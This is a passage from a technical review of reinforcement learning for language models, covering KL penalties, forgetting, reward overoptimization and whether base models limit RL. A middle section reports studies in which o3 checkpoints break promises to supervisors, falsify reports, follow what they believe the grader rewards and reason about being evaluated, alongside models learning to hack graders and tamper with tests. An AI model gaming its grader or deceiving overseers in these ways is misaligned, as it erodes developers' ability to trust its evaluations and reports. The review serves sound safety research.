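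The studies also differ in whether something other than a KL penalty was already maintaining entropy. Mistral's system kept generating responses while the weights changed, so rollouts often came partly from older versions of the policy and clipping could take effect. Pu and colleagues made one update per batch, which left clipping inactive. Kakkar and colleagues raised their upper clipping limit as DAPO does, but they made only one pass over each batch, so the higher limit may have had little effect. If this explanation is right, a KL penalty and a looser upper limit can partly substitute for each other. A direct test would vary both from the same checkpoint, with several seeds for each combination.

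The evidence so far supports using a small KL penalty when a run revisits few tasks or loses entropy quickly, but it doesn't support a single rule for every run. Pu and colleagues used β = 0.01 when they trained Qwen3.5-9B to repair software, a hundred times the AppWorld value. A penalty also doesn't guarantee varied answers, because in Dymetman's analysis a very small β can still push a real network towards a few correct ones.

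### Distance from the start and forgetting

A KL penalty might also protect abilities that RL doesn't train. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured only on prompts from the new task, predicted how much ability the model had lost on other tasks. Developers can measure this divergence during a run without testing everything the model used to know.

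They established the relationship most clearly in a toy experiment. A small network learned to classify pictures of digits and of clothing, then trained further on whether digits were odd or even. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing (R² = 0.96). In their language-model experiments, which started from Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, the figure was 71%. (The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes 0.96 when it summarises the result, but only the toy experiment reached that.)

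Forgetting seems to depend more on the distance from the original model than on the training algorithm. In the toy experiment, the team calculated the fully correct set of answers closest to the original model and used it for SFT. The network then forgot even less than it did under RL.

Shenfeld and colleagues ran RL without a penalty and it still caused little forgetting, so this doesn't settle the argument over penalties. Mistral also used no penalty, and its main model scored 87.4% on an instruction-following test after RL, compared with 86.8% before. Its score for calling software functions barely changed. The relationship covers both SFT and RL runs, and since RL caused so little forgetting, much of the variation it explains probably comes from SFT. It may therefore be less accurate for predicting differences between two RL recipes.

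### Less is known about conduct

Nearly all of these results concern accuracy, the variety of correct answers or the retention of skills. The experiments with clipping limits, entropy bonuses and β schedules didn't measure reward hacking, sycophancy or how models handle harmful requests. Of the benchmarks Shenfeld and colleagues used, only TruthfulQA comes close to measuring conduct, by testing whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

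*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models with more severe entropy collapse were also worse calibrated. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Users who rely on a poorly calibrated model's confidence could be misled even if its accuracy had improved, so this result is the nearest thing to a finding about honesty. The association doesn't prove that preserving entropy would improve calibration.

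*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that models tend to check their work and correct mistakes at points where entropy is high. A training recipe that lets entropy collapse might therefore make models do this less. But the finding is again a correlation, and it concerns how a model reasons rather than how it treats people.

The experiment described earlier, in which a KL penalty on the model's predictions of the prompt suppressed reward hacking, is more direct evidence that a KL term can change behavior. The usual penalty applies to the model's responses instead, but the worked example with the coding exploit showed that it could in principle have an equally large effect.

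Entropy control could help or harm. A looser upper clipping limit lets the probability of any rare, well-rewarded response rise further, whether the response is a clever proof or a way to cheat the tests. If the policy collapses onto either honest solutions or cheating, it may never sample the other. A KL penalty can also help or harm, because it pulls the policy towards the pre-RL checkpoint's behaviour. If SFT has produced a model that flatters its users, the penalty will help preserve the flattery.

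## Does longer training change the behaviour or only strengthen it?

A KL penalty makes a policy move away from its starting point more slowly, but a longer run gives it more time to move. The later model may do more often what the earlier one did occasionally. It may also respond to circumstances that didn't affect the earlier one. This second change would be harder to predict from how often the earlier model misbehaved.

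### When the score rises and quality falls

The oldest careful measurements are of response quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) started RL from GPT-3 models that had been through SFT. The reward came from small reward models, networks trained to predict which responses people prefer. Human ratings are expensive, so a larger reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human raters. It labelled the smaller models' training data, and its scores were treated as the true quality of the responses after RL.

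As the policy moved away from its start, the score from the smaller reward model kept rising, while true quality rose, peaked and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in true quality fitted

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \log d)$$

where α and γ are constants estimated from the data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\gamma - 1}$, and the gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so d grew roughly in proportion to the length of the run. If the formula held that far out, a developer who trained for 2.7 times as long as the best stopping point would end up with a model no better than the one RL started from.

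The KL divergence at which quality peaked depended mostly on the reward model. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same point, whereas γ changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. Someone with only the policy's weights could not have predicted when quality would start to fall.

Recent work supports the general shape more than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. They derived a limit on the gain in true quality that is roughly proportional to

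$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, further movement brings no more improvement and may do harm.

With between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the peak closely followed the square root of log M (R² of 0.97 to 0.99 when the labels had no noise), but for the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted almost equally well. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted stored responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct instead of training a policy. Their method approximates the optimum under a KL penalty but doesn't reproduce how RL gets there.

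In some runs, scores do not peak and then fall sharply, at least within the length of the run. *ViCo* (2026), which trains models to reproduce charts by writing code, doubled its usual run to 2,000 steps. The reward and an independent judge's score rose together, and after step 1,500 the judge's score slipped only from 3.6 to 3.5. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports two settings in which the grader had a bias, such as a preference for polite closing lines, that the model never learned to exploit. The paper suggests that the model might have learned to in a much longer run. This is plausible because the toy coding model switched to its exploit only after a long plateau, but nobody has tried the longer run.

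### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

A curve of average quality doesn't show why the responses changed. During training, a model that does what its developers intend can look identical to one that does whatever the grader seems to reward, as with the two motives in Geodesic's toy model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research call the second tendency reward-seeking. They measured it by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes to match.

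Their method works like this:

1. Take one checkpoint and make two copies.
2. Fine-tune the first copy on about 9,200 synthetic documents, such as news articles, internal memos and style guides. Half imply that the grader prefers one option, say list comprehensions in Python code. The other half imply that another authority, say the users, prefers the alternative, for-loops.
3. Fine-tune the second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
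4. Give both copies the same tasks, without mentioning any preferences, and count how often each uses list comprehensions.

The measure is the gap between the copies in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \text{logit}\,R_1 - \text{logit}\,R_2$$

Here $R_1$ is the rate of list comprehensions in the copy that believes the grader prefers them, and $R_2$ is the rate in the other copy. A positive gap means that the model follows what it believes the grader prefers.

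The documents describe a second authority because, in earlier versions with only one authority's preference, models inferred that everyone else shared it. A change in behaviour could then have been an attempt to please the users. The documents also never show an AI model acting on the preferences, because the fine-tuned copies might then just imitate that model.

To test the method, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to favour the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to favour. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to favour users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

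### Four checkpoints from one o3 run

The main experiment used four checkpoints from an RL run that OpenAI did while developing its reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and came before any safety training. All four came from partway through the run, so even the earliest checkpoint had already been through some RL.

In one test, Broken Promises Coding, the model needs a restricted tool to finish a programming task, but to get access it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It therefore can't finish the task honestly. This time the documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the task finished. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

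| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds that the model would break its promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. A second test, in which the model is under pressure to falsify a regulatory report, also showed a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

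However, the early checkpoint broke promises far more often before it read any documents than after it read either set, and the late checkpoint's 87% is close to its own untreated rate. So the documents made neither model less honest. Telling the late checkpoint that the grader rewards honesty made it far more honest, while telling it the opposite changed little. This may be because the late checkpoint already behaved as if finishing the task was what counted. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents also made honesty more prominent in general, which would have lowered all four rates of promise-breaking.

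The coding-style experiments are broader, but their results are less dramatic. For each checkpoint, the team fine-tuned 36 copies to cover three style choices and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. They tested the copies on 14 coding evaluations. On average, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other three authorities grew between the early and late checkpoints, with an estimated probability of 1.000 in each case. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, although the one between users and EU law probably grew too (0.98).

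The trend varied a lot by task. It was clear on short Python tasks and on Broken Promises Coding. On a set of ordinary programming exercises, the probability that the grader's advantage over users had grown was only 0.60 to 0.81, and on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, that advantage probably shrank.

These probabilities cover only the noise from sampling a limited number of responses, not variation between fine-tuned copies, because each rate comes from a single copy. When the team repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the rates stayed within 6 points of each other, though the repeats shared more than 80% of their documents. Variation of that size is far too small to explain the change in the promise-breaking gap from 16 to 78 points. Variation between RL runs is a bigger worry, because the study follows one run of one model family, and repeat runs of the same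 recipe can differ widely.

The late checkpoint might just be better at recalling the documents. Among the longest reasoning traces on ten of the evaluations, the share that mentioned the documents' claims rose from about 1% to 11%. The average gap still grew when the team kept only the responses whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. But on those ten evaluations the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses, which weakens this check.

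The result differed in a simpler version of the experiment, where the team stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt. Both checkpoints sided with the grader, but the tendency did not grow consistently with training. With the preferences in the user's message, the gap between the grader and users rose from 56 points at the early checkpoint to 69 at the later one, while the gap between the grader and OpenAI's leadership fell from 50 to 48. With the preferences in the system or developer message, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps.

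Højmark and colleagues say this happens because the late checkpoint more often treats a stated conflict as a test, which makes its choices harder to interpret. They may well be right, but one of their reasons for trusting the documents over the prompts is partly circular, because it relies on the documents giving the ordering they expected. The method's success on models with known preferences is better support.

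### Reasoning about graders during the run

The models' written reasoning also changed over the same run. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) defines metagaming as reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given. On alignment evaluations, the share of responses in which the model said it might be in an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the run contained no alignment environments. That share stayed at zero on capability evaluations, but metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of evaluation.

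In the report-falsification test, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. The increase also depended on the prompt. In one test of deliberate underperformance, remarks about being evaluated became more common during training when the model was told that a high score would block its deployment, but not when it was told that a low score would.

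The model's actions changed less than its reasoning. In a test where the model could give a safety board false copies of its survey answers, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but ended close to where it began. Throughout training, the model very rarely succeeded at reward hacking, so frequent rewards for cheating are unlikely to have caused the increase in metagaming.

Training after the capabilities run changed the model's behaviour in opposite directions on different tests. Between the end of that run and the released o3, misaligned actions in the report-falsification test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7%. In the underperformance test, misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, and metagaming from 23.5% to 54.5%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya caution that where metagaming fell, the model may only have stopped putting it into words.

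Højmark and colleagues cite some evidence from another developer. Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 found that the model's activations distinguish environments that are easier to exploit from those that are harder. This distinction became stronger over training, as did reasoning about graders that the model did not write down. Suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

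### New disposition or old one amplified?

*Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) describes RL as only reweighting what the starting model might already do. By that description, almost nothing RL produces is new in a strict sense. It would be more useful to call a disposition new if no realistic amount of sampling or prompting could have revealed it in the model before RL.

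How often a model shows a behaviour before RL can be a poor predictor of how often it will show it afterwards, even when RL clearly amplifies the behaviour. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained eight off-the-shelf models on number puzzles with an exploitable grader, and only two learned to exploit it. It then gave models SFT on about 15,600 examples, 1.2% of which showed the exploit, before starting RL. These models still almost never exploited the grader at the start of RL, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached peak rates of 80% to 90%, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero after the same SFT. The starting rates were too similar to predict which models would learn the exploit.

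The strongest hint that o3's behaviour changed in kind is that its two promise-breaking rates moved in opposite directions. One rose from 40% to 87%, while the other fell from 24% to 9%. If RL had simply made promise-breaking more common, both would have risen. Someone who tracked only the overall rate could have missed these opposite shifts.

Amplification can produce the same pattern, however, if what RL amplifies is a strategy rather than an action. Suppose that in a share w of attempts the model does whatever it believes the grader rewards, and that in the rest it ignores the grader and breaks its promise at some fixed rate q. The two rates in the table are then

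$$w + (1-w)\,q \quad\text{and}\quad (1-w)\,q$$

and the gap between them is exactly w. On this account, grader-following grew from 16% of attempts to 78%, while q went from about 29% to 41%. With two unknowns for two measurements, the model was bound to fit, so the fit is no evidence that it is true. It does show that the o3 figures are compatible with a tendency that was already there and grew about fivefold.

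Other results from the early checkpoint also support amplification. It sided strongly with the grader when the prompt stated the preferences. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, both checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in about 30% of responses. The team didn't test a checkpoint from before RL, so the tendency could have come from pretraining, SFT or the first part of the RL run.

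The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, which used RL to train gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks until they tampered with tests. It started from the released versions, which had already been post-trained. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, which looks like amplification. In Kimi K2.5 it rose from 2 to 15, and the starting gap was so close to zero that the behaviour could be new. However, the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may mean little to a model from another company.

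The reasoning behind a behaviour can also change while the behaviour stays the same. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) used a flawed grader to train a model with RL. The share of solutions that passed the grader rose to 86%, while the share that passed a stricter check peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. At step 40, the model's reasoning about a fixed set of hacks described them as correct solutions in 82% of cases. By step 200 that had fallen to 14%, and in 74% of cases the reasoning described the output as wrong. It had already done so in 11% of cases at step 40, so this too could be a rare pattern that became more common.

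To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to apply the same measurement to the base model, the SFT checkpoint and several points in more than one RL run. If they detected grader-following before RL, they could check whether it then grew as expected from its starting share and advantage. Finding no gap would be harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and fine-tuning extensively before the method worked, and they warn that on an unfamiliar model, such a result could mean either that the tendency is absent or that the fine-tuning failed to instil the belief. This ambiguity would be worst for a base model, which has never had a grader.

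## Does the base model set a ceiling on what RL can produce?

Most of the debate over whether RL creates anything new concerns mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and anyone with the weights can sample thousands of attempts. If an RL-trained model can do only what its base model already did occasionally, the base model sets a ceiling, and a forecaster could list the possible results of an RL run by sampling from the base model for long enough.

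### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing pass@k at small and large values of k, where pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. In the mathematics comparisons, RL started from true base models, mainly Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B and Llama 3.1 8B. The six benchmarks ranged from school word problems to AIME 2024.

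The RL-trained models solved more problems than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. The pattern also held for programming and for questions about images, though those runs started from models that had already been fine-tuned.

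Yue and colleagues also trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. These are its scores on 821 other problems from the same collection:

| Updates | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy nearly tripled, while the share of problems that the model could solve at all fell by five points. A small example shows how both can happen. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts, and RL raises the first rate to 60% and lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 2% to 30%, but pass@256 falls from about 99% to 50%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes such losses to chance in sampling. If the model uses both right and wrong approaches to a problem and training happens to sample too few of the right ones,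 the policy can converge on a wrong one.

The base and RL-trained models also solved almost the same problems. One RL-trained 7B model solved 19 AIME problems at least once, and its base model solved all of those and four more. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) similarly tested the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 29 school-level problems that the model got wrong with its most likely answer but got right after RL. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

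Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, got past this limit in the comparison by Yue and colleagues. A distilled 7B model beat its base model at every number of attempts, so the limit doesn't come from the size of the network. Results from much larger models are at least compatible with this. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied RL directly to base models with 104 billion and 1 trillion parameters. After the first stage of RL, the models scored 65.3% and 84.2% respectively on AIME 2026, while a distilled version of the smaller model scored 78.0%.

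### How much do 256 attempts prove?

A model can get a right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems given 1,024 attempts at each. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that the base model could guess without reasoning, and read the successful attempts at the hardest remaining problems. Leaving out one ambiguous case, they found sound reasoning for five of the six problems that the base model had solved, and for four of the six that the RL-trained model had solved. The sample is small, but the programming results support the finding, since a wrong program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

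The evidence that RL adds little is stronger than the evidence that it narrows what a model can do. When the team compared six RL algorithms from the same 7B base model, pass@256 on the held-out competition problems was between 67.0% and 69.7% after training, against 69.1% before. Three algorithms scored slightly above the base model and three slightly below. The table shows a clear decline only when one GRPO run was continued for longer.

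Game-playing systems are a counterexample to any general ceiling. AlphaGo Zero began with random play and became stronger than any human at Go. Yue and colleagues argue that language models differ because they have vastly more possible actions than a Go player. RL therefore needs a pretrained model to find any reward at all, but starting from that model also keeps the search close to what the model already does. On this account, the ceiling is a practical limit on what a training run can find, even though almost any behaviour could be mathematically optimal.

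### RL settles on one of the formats it inherits

A behaviour is hard to trace back to pretraining when developers keep the data secret. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Echo Chamber* by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The data combined general mathematical text with sets of worked problems in recognisable formats. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are written in different styles of code, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary language. The researchers then ran RL directly on these base models, rewarding correct answers to school-level problems.

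Within one pass through the RL problems, the main 150M model came to write almost all its answers in the TinyGSM format. Its accuracy rose most sharply during the same period, but its pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end. Other pretraining mixtures also led to a single dominant format.

The base model's behavior did not always predict which format would dominate after RL. When the pretraining data contained four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, the 150M base model used that format in 62% of its answers and TinyGSM in 28%, but RL moved it to TinyGSM. With eight copies, the starting shares were similar and the TinyGSM answers were still more accurate, but RL moved the model to OpenMathInstruct1, and it ended up less accurate than the four-copy model. In a 1B model, ordinary language was the rarest format before RL and the dominant one afterwards, although a 150M model with the same pretraining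 data ended up with TinyGSM.

Most runs converged on the format that was most accurate at the start, so the base model was informative about the outcome. The training recipe also had some influence, since a KL penalty ten times as strong preserved some ordinary-language answers without much loss of accuracy.

SFT can also supply the strategies that RL selects from. *Select and Improve* (2026) fine-tuned models on synthetic problems to reason only forwards, only backwards, or in either direction. RL from the one-strategy checkpoints levelled off at about 60% and 50% on harder problems. RL from the checkpoint with both strategies did better because it could match the strategy to the type of problem.

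### Two results that seem to break the ceiling

In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers used RL to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual, on a mixture of tasks that included unfamiliar logic puzzles. They found many tasks on which the starting model never produced a correct answer, however often they sampled it, and the trained model succeeded every time. The starting model had already been distilled from DeepSeek's R1, so the result concerns a fine-tuned checkpoint rather than pretrained weights.

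If a base model "never" solves a problem in a test, that only means it failed in every attempt sampled. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will usually fail 256 times in a row. The sampling settings matter too. Yue and colleagues trained at a temperature of 1.0 but tested at 0.6 with the least likely tokens excluded, which makes rare continuations even rarer. An RL run can therefore produce solutions that a test of the same model misses.

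*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) took the problems that the starting policy failed in all 256 attempts and retested them after each pass of training. Some became solvable, but a larger number of solvable problems became unsolvable over the same period, so the overall pass@256 didn't show the gains. This makes the flat totals in other studies ambiguous, because the number of solvable problems can stay constant while the set of problems changes.

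*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* attributes the apparent ceiling to SFT. The study pretrained a 1B model on 50 billion tokens and ran RL from intermediate checkpoints. On school-level mathematics, RL directly from a base checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, for example, RL raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18%. When SFT came first, it raised pass@32 substantially, and the RL that followed raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. The paper suggests that RL had little left to discover because SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions.

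This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also started their mathematics runs from base models and still found that the base models did better at large k. Their models had far more pretraining, which perhaps included enough worked solutions to have the same effect as SFT. The two studies also differ in the maximum number of attempts they tested. Base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to match the RL-trained models, so a test that ends at 32 attempts could miss the crossover.

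Part of the gain may be better formatting, although the base checkpoints got eight worked examples in the prompt. For some checkpoints taken between 4 and 10 billion tokens, RL runs with certain seeds brought no improvement. The team reported the runs that did, so the early results show what RL can achieve rather than what a developer should expect from one run.

The gains from direct RL were weaker on harder, competition-style mathematics. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text to pretraining increased these gains much more than quadrupling the model's size did. Using more rollouts made no difference to the final outcome. Any ceiling on what RL can produce therefore seems to depend on the pretraining data.

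### Counting groups that contain a success

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* linked learning to the number of rollout groups that contain a success, which suggests how these results could be consistent with each other.

The team pretrained small language models, most with 10.7 million parameters, on 9 million text games. In a typical game, a locked chest blocks the way out. A key normally opens it 80% of the time, but one lock in 20 has changed, and then only another tool, such as a hammer, works. After two failures with the key, the chance that the lock has changed is

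$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^2} \approx 57\%$$

so a player with one try left should switch to the hammer. The team controlled how often the pretraining games showed this switch, from once in 23 decisions after two failures to once in 23,000. RL then started directly from the base models, with a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time.

At the most common level, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch. At one in 232 or rarer, none of 90 runs did, and RL cut the base model's small probability of the hammer by between a quarter and a half. With four or eight times as much training, however, 15 of 20 runs from the one-in-232 models learned to switch, so the earlier failures at that level were not evidence of a ceiling set by the base model.

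To predict which runs succeed, let $q_i$ be the chance that one attempt by the base model on problem i switches at the right moment and wins. Each group has N attempts, and the run shows each problem r times. The expected number of successful groups is

$$D = \sum_i r\left[1-(1-q_i)^N\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one attempt in a group succeeds with the switch. Runs had a 10% chance of learning the switch when D was about 10, a 50% chance when it was about 35, and a 90% chance when it was about 80.

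This explains why group size mattered even when the total number of attempts stayed at 102,400. With groups of 4 or 16, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch, but with groups of 256, only 1 of 10 did. At that size, the attempts cover only 400 problems, about 20 of which would have a changed lock, and a second success in the same group adds little. Training on the same 400 problems eight times each raised the number of successful runs from 1 to all 10.

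If a behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each rollout, a run of 100,000 rollouts would produce it 0.1 times on average and has about a 90% chance of never producing it. On the team's fitted curve, the chance of learning it is about one in 10,000. Reaching 35 successes would take 35 million rollouts if the probability stayed constant. A behaviour that starts at one in 1,000 would appear about 100 times in the same 100,000 rollouts, which gives it a good chance of being learned if the successes fall in different groups. A test with 256 attempts would usually find neither behaviour, even though RL would probably learn the more common one.

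#### Does the count hold for other recipes?

The team repeated seven of its tests under its own recipe and twelve variations, for 910 runs in all. The variations included changes to the learning rate, the optimiser, how the advantage was calculated, the KL penalty and model size. In all thirteen settings, the number of successful groups predicted learning better than the number of successful attempts or the number of distinct problems solved.

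But the number of successful groups a run needed depended on the training recipe. A lower learning rate or a simpler optimiser multiplied it by two to three, and a strong KL penalty by about one and a half. The formula that the team fitted to all thirteen settings failed for recipes outside the range of its data, so a forecaster with an unfamiliar recipe would know to count successful groups but wouldn't know how many the run needed.

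Nobody has yet tested the count on a full-sized language model. The team tried the games on OLMo 3 7B. Even the final instruction-tuned version won only 60% of ordinary games, mostly because of invalid moves, so RL on it was not practical.

The LeetCode loophole gives a rough comparison from a real model, Qwen3-4B. Hacking took over after 100 updates, and at its starting rate the model would have used or attempted the exploit about 23 times in that period. That is the same order of magnitude as the threshold in the puzzle world, but the exploit earned far more reward than most honest attempts, and the agreement may be a coincidence.

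One result complicates the claim in the paper's title. In most runs, the model learned to switch tools for all nine kinds of obstacle or for none. In one successful run, it never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general habit of changing tools after failures. So a forecaster could correctly count zero successes for a specific behaviour, and RL could still produce it by reinforcing a broader habit that includes it. Similarly, RL on one set of questions taught a model to refuse a different set.

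### What happens when researchers change the starting probability?

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen models to produce an exact line from a film. The reward was all or nothing, apart from a length penalty. The table shows how often each unmodified model produced the line.

| Model | Before RL | After RL |
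|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

They then used SFT to change the line's probability before RL. RL brought every model above 92% when SFT had raised that probability to between 8% and 43%, but every model stayed at zero when SFT had suppressed the line. Qwen3-8B could therefore finish at 0% or 100% under the same reward, depending on the earlier SFT.

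Giving partial credit can also make a rare behaviour easier to reach through RL. When Clay and colleagues rewarded text close to the target, Qwen3-1.7B produced the exact line nearly 50% of the time instead of 10%. They saw a larger effect on a single AIME problem, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved in 3.9% of attempts before RL. Its success rate rose to 10.2% under a pass/fail reward and to 92.2% when a grader gave credit for five intermediate results.

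Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently detailed reward can teach behaviours that the base model almost never shows. The AIME experiment is weak support for this, because the model already answered correctly in five of 128 attempts (3.9%) before training, and the grader already had the steps of a solution. But it does show that the starting probability isn't enough to forecast the result of training. One model started at 3.5% on the film line and finished at 99.9%, while another started at 3.9% on the AIME problem and finished at 10% or 92%, depending on the reward.

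A developer can also help the model get its first successes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used a teacher to give a little guidance on problems that the model never solved. Once some rollouts succeeded and others failed, the difference provided a training signal for RL, and pass@256 improved more consistently than under ordinary RL.

### Can component skills predict the result?

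A success count of zero doesn't show how close the model is to succeeding. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) proposed also measuring whether the model can carry out each step of a solution separately. A model that has mastered every step might only need to learn to combine them, while one that lacks a step might need more SFT or midtraining before RL.

Qu tested the idea with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, wrapping round after nine. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both. Three small models learned different parts of the task through SFT, and RL started from those checkpoints.

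After SFT had taught the two operations separately, all three models performed each one almost perfectly but solved none of 150 problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts per problem. After RL, the two Qwen models still solved none, while Gemma 3 1B averaged 48% across three seeds. Qu later found that, before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 RL training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Success on the training problems before RL was therefore a better guide to the outcome than success on the test problems, which fits the idea that a model learns during RL from the answers it samples.

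SFT on just 100 combined examples made a large difference. Qwen3-1.7B then started RL at 6% accuracy and finished at 45%. Its pass@64 also rose from 18% to 48%, so RL made more problems solvable within a realistic number of attempts.

Testing the skills separately worked less well. Some checkpoints had been trained on the second operation only within 300 combined examples. They got it wrong almost every time when Qu tested it alone, but sometimes used it correctly in a full solution. RL raised their accuracy from under 1% to between 17% and 40%. A forecaster who relied on the separate tests would have concluded that these models lacked a necessary skill. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that measuring component skills improves on counting full solutions.

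### Following a model from pretraining to RL

The best evidence that pretraining determines performance under a fixed recipe comes from chess. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used SFT on lines of possible moves and RL on chess puzzles. They ran RL on four of the model sizes, using many pretraining checkpoints and giving each the same kind of SFT first.

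Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts moves in unseen human games, predicted puzzle accuracy after RL very well, with a rank correlation of −0.93 with little RL and −0.99 with the most. (A value of −1 would mean that models with lower loss always had higher accuracy.) Surprisingly, the loss predicted accuracy after a long RL run better than it predicted accuracy just before RL. Models with more pretraining data also tended to improve faster during RL. The team found a similar pattern in mathematics with checkpoints from a 1B language model.

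This is a success for a measurement taken before RL. But every run used much the same tasks, reward and algorithm, so the result can be used to rank starting models under that recipe but not to predict the effect of a different reward. The result is also about accuracy on puzzles with a single best move, so models had little room to reach a high score in different ways.

Shen and colleagues then examined how RL changed the probability of individual moves. If RL only sharpened the SFT policy, it would raise every move's probability to the same power and rescale, shifting probability from unlikely moves to likely ones. This rule fitted the changes only moderately well. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the SFT model already favoured. On hard ones, it raised some correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves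 that were already likely. The strengthening of wrong moves helps explain why pass@16 barely improved in the larger models even as pass@1 rose.

Shen and colleagues describe the promoted moves as nearly absent before RL, but their 5% threshold is too high for that description. A move with a probability of 4% would appear in almost half of all groups of 16 rollouts, so its discovery is consistent with the count of successful groups.

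### What would a ceiling tell a forecaster?

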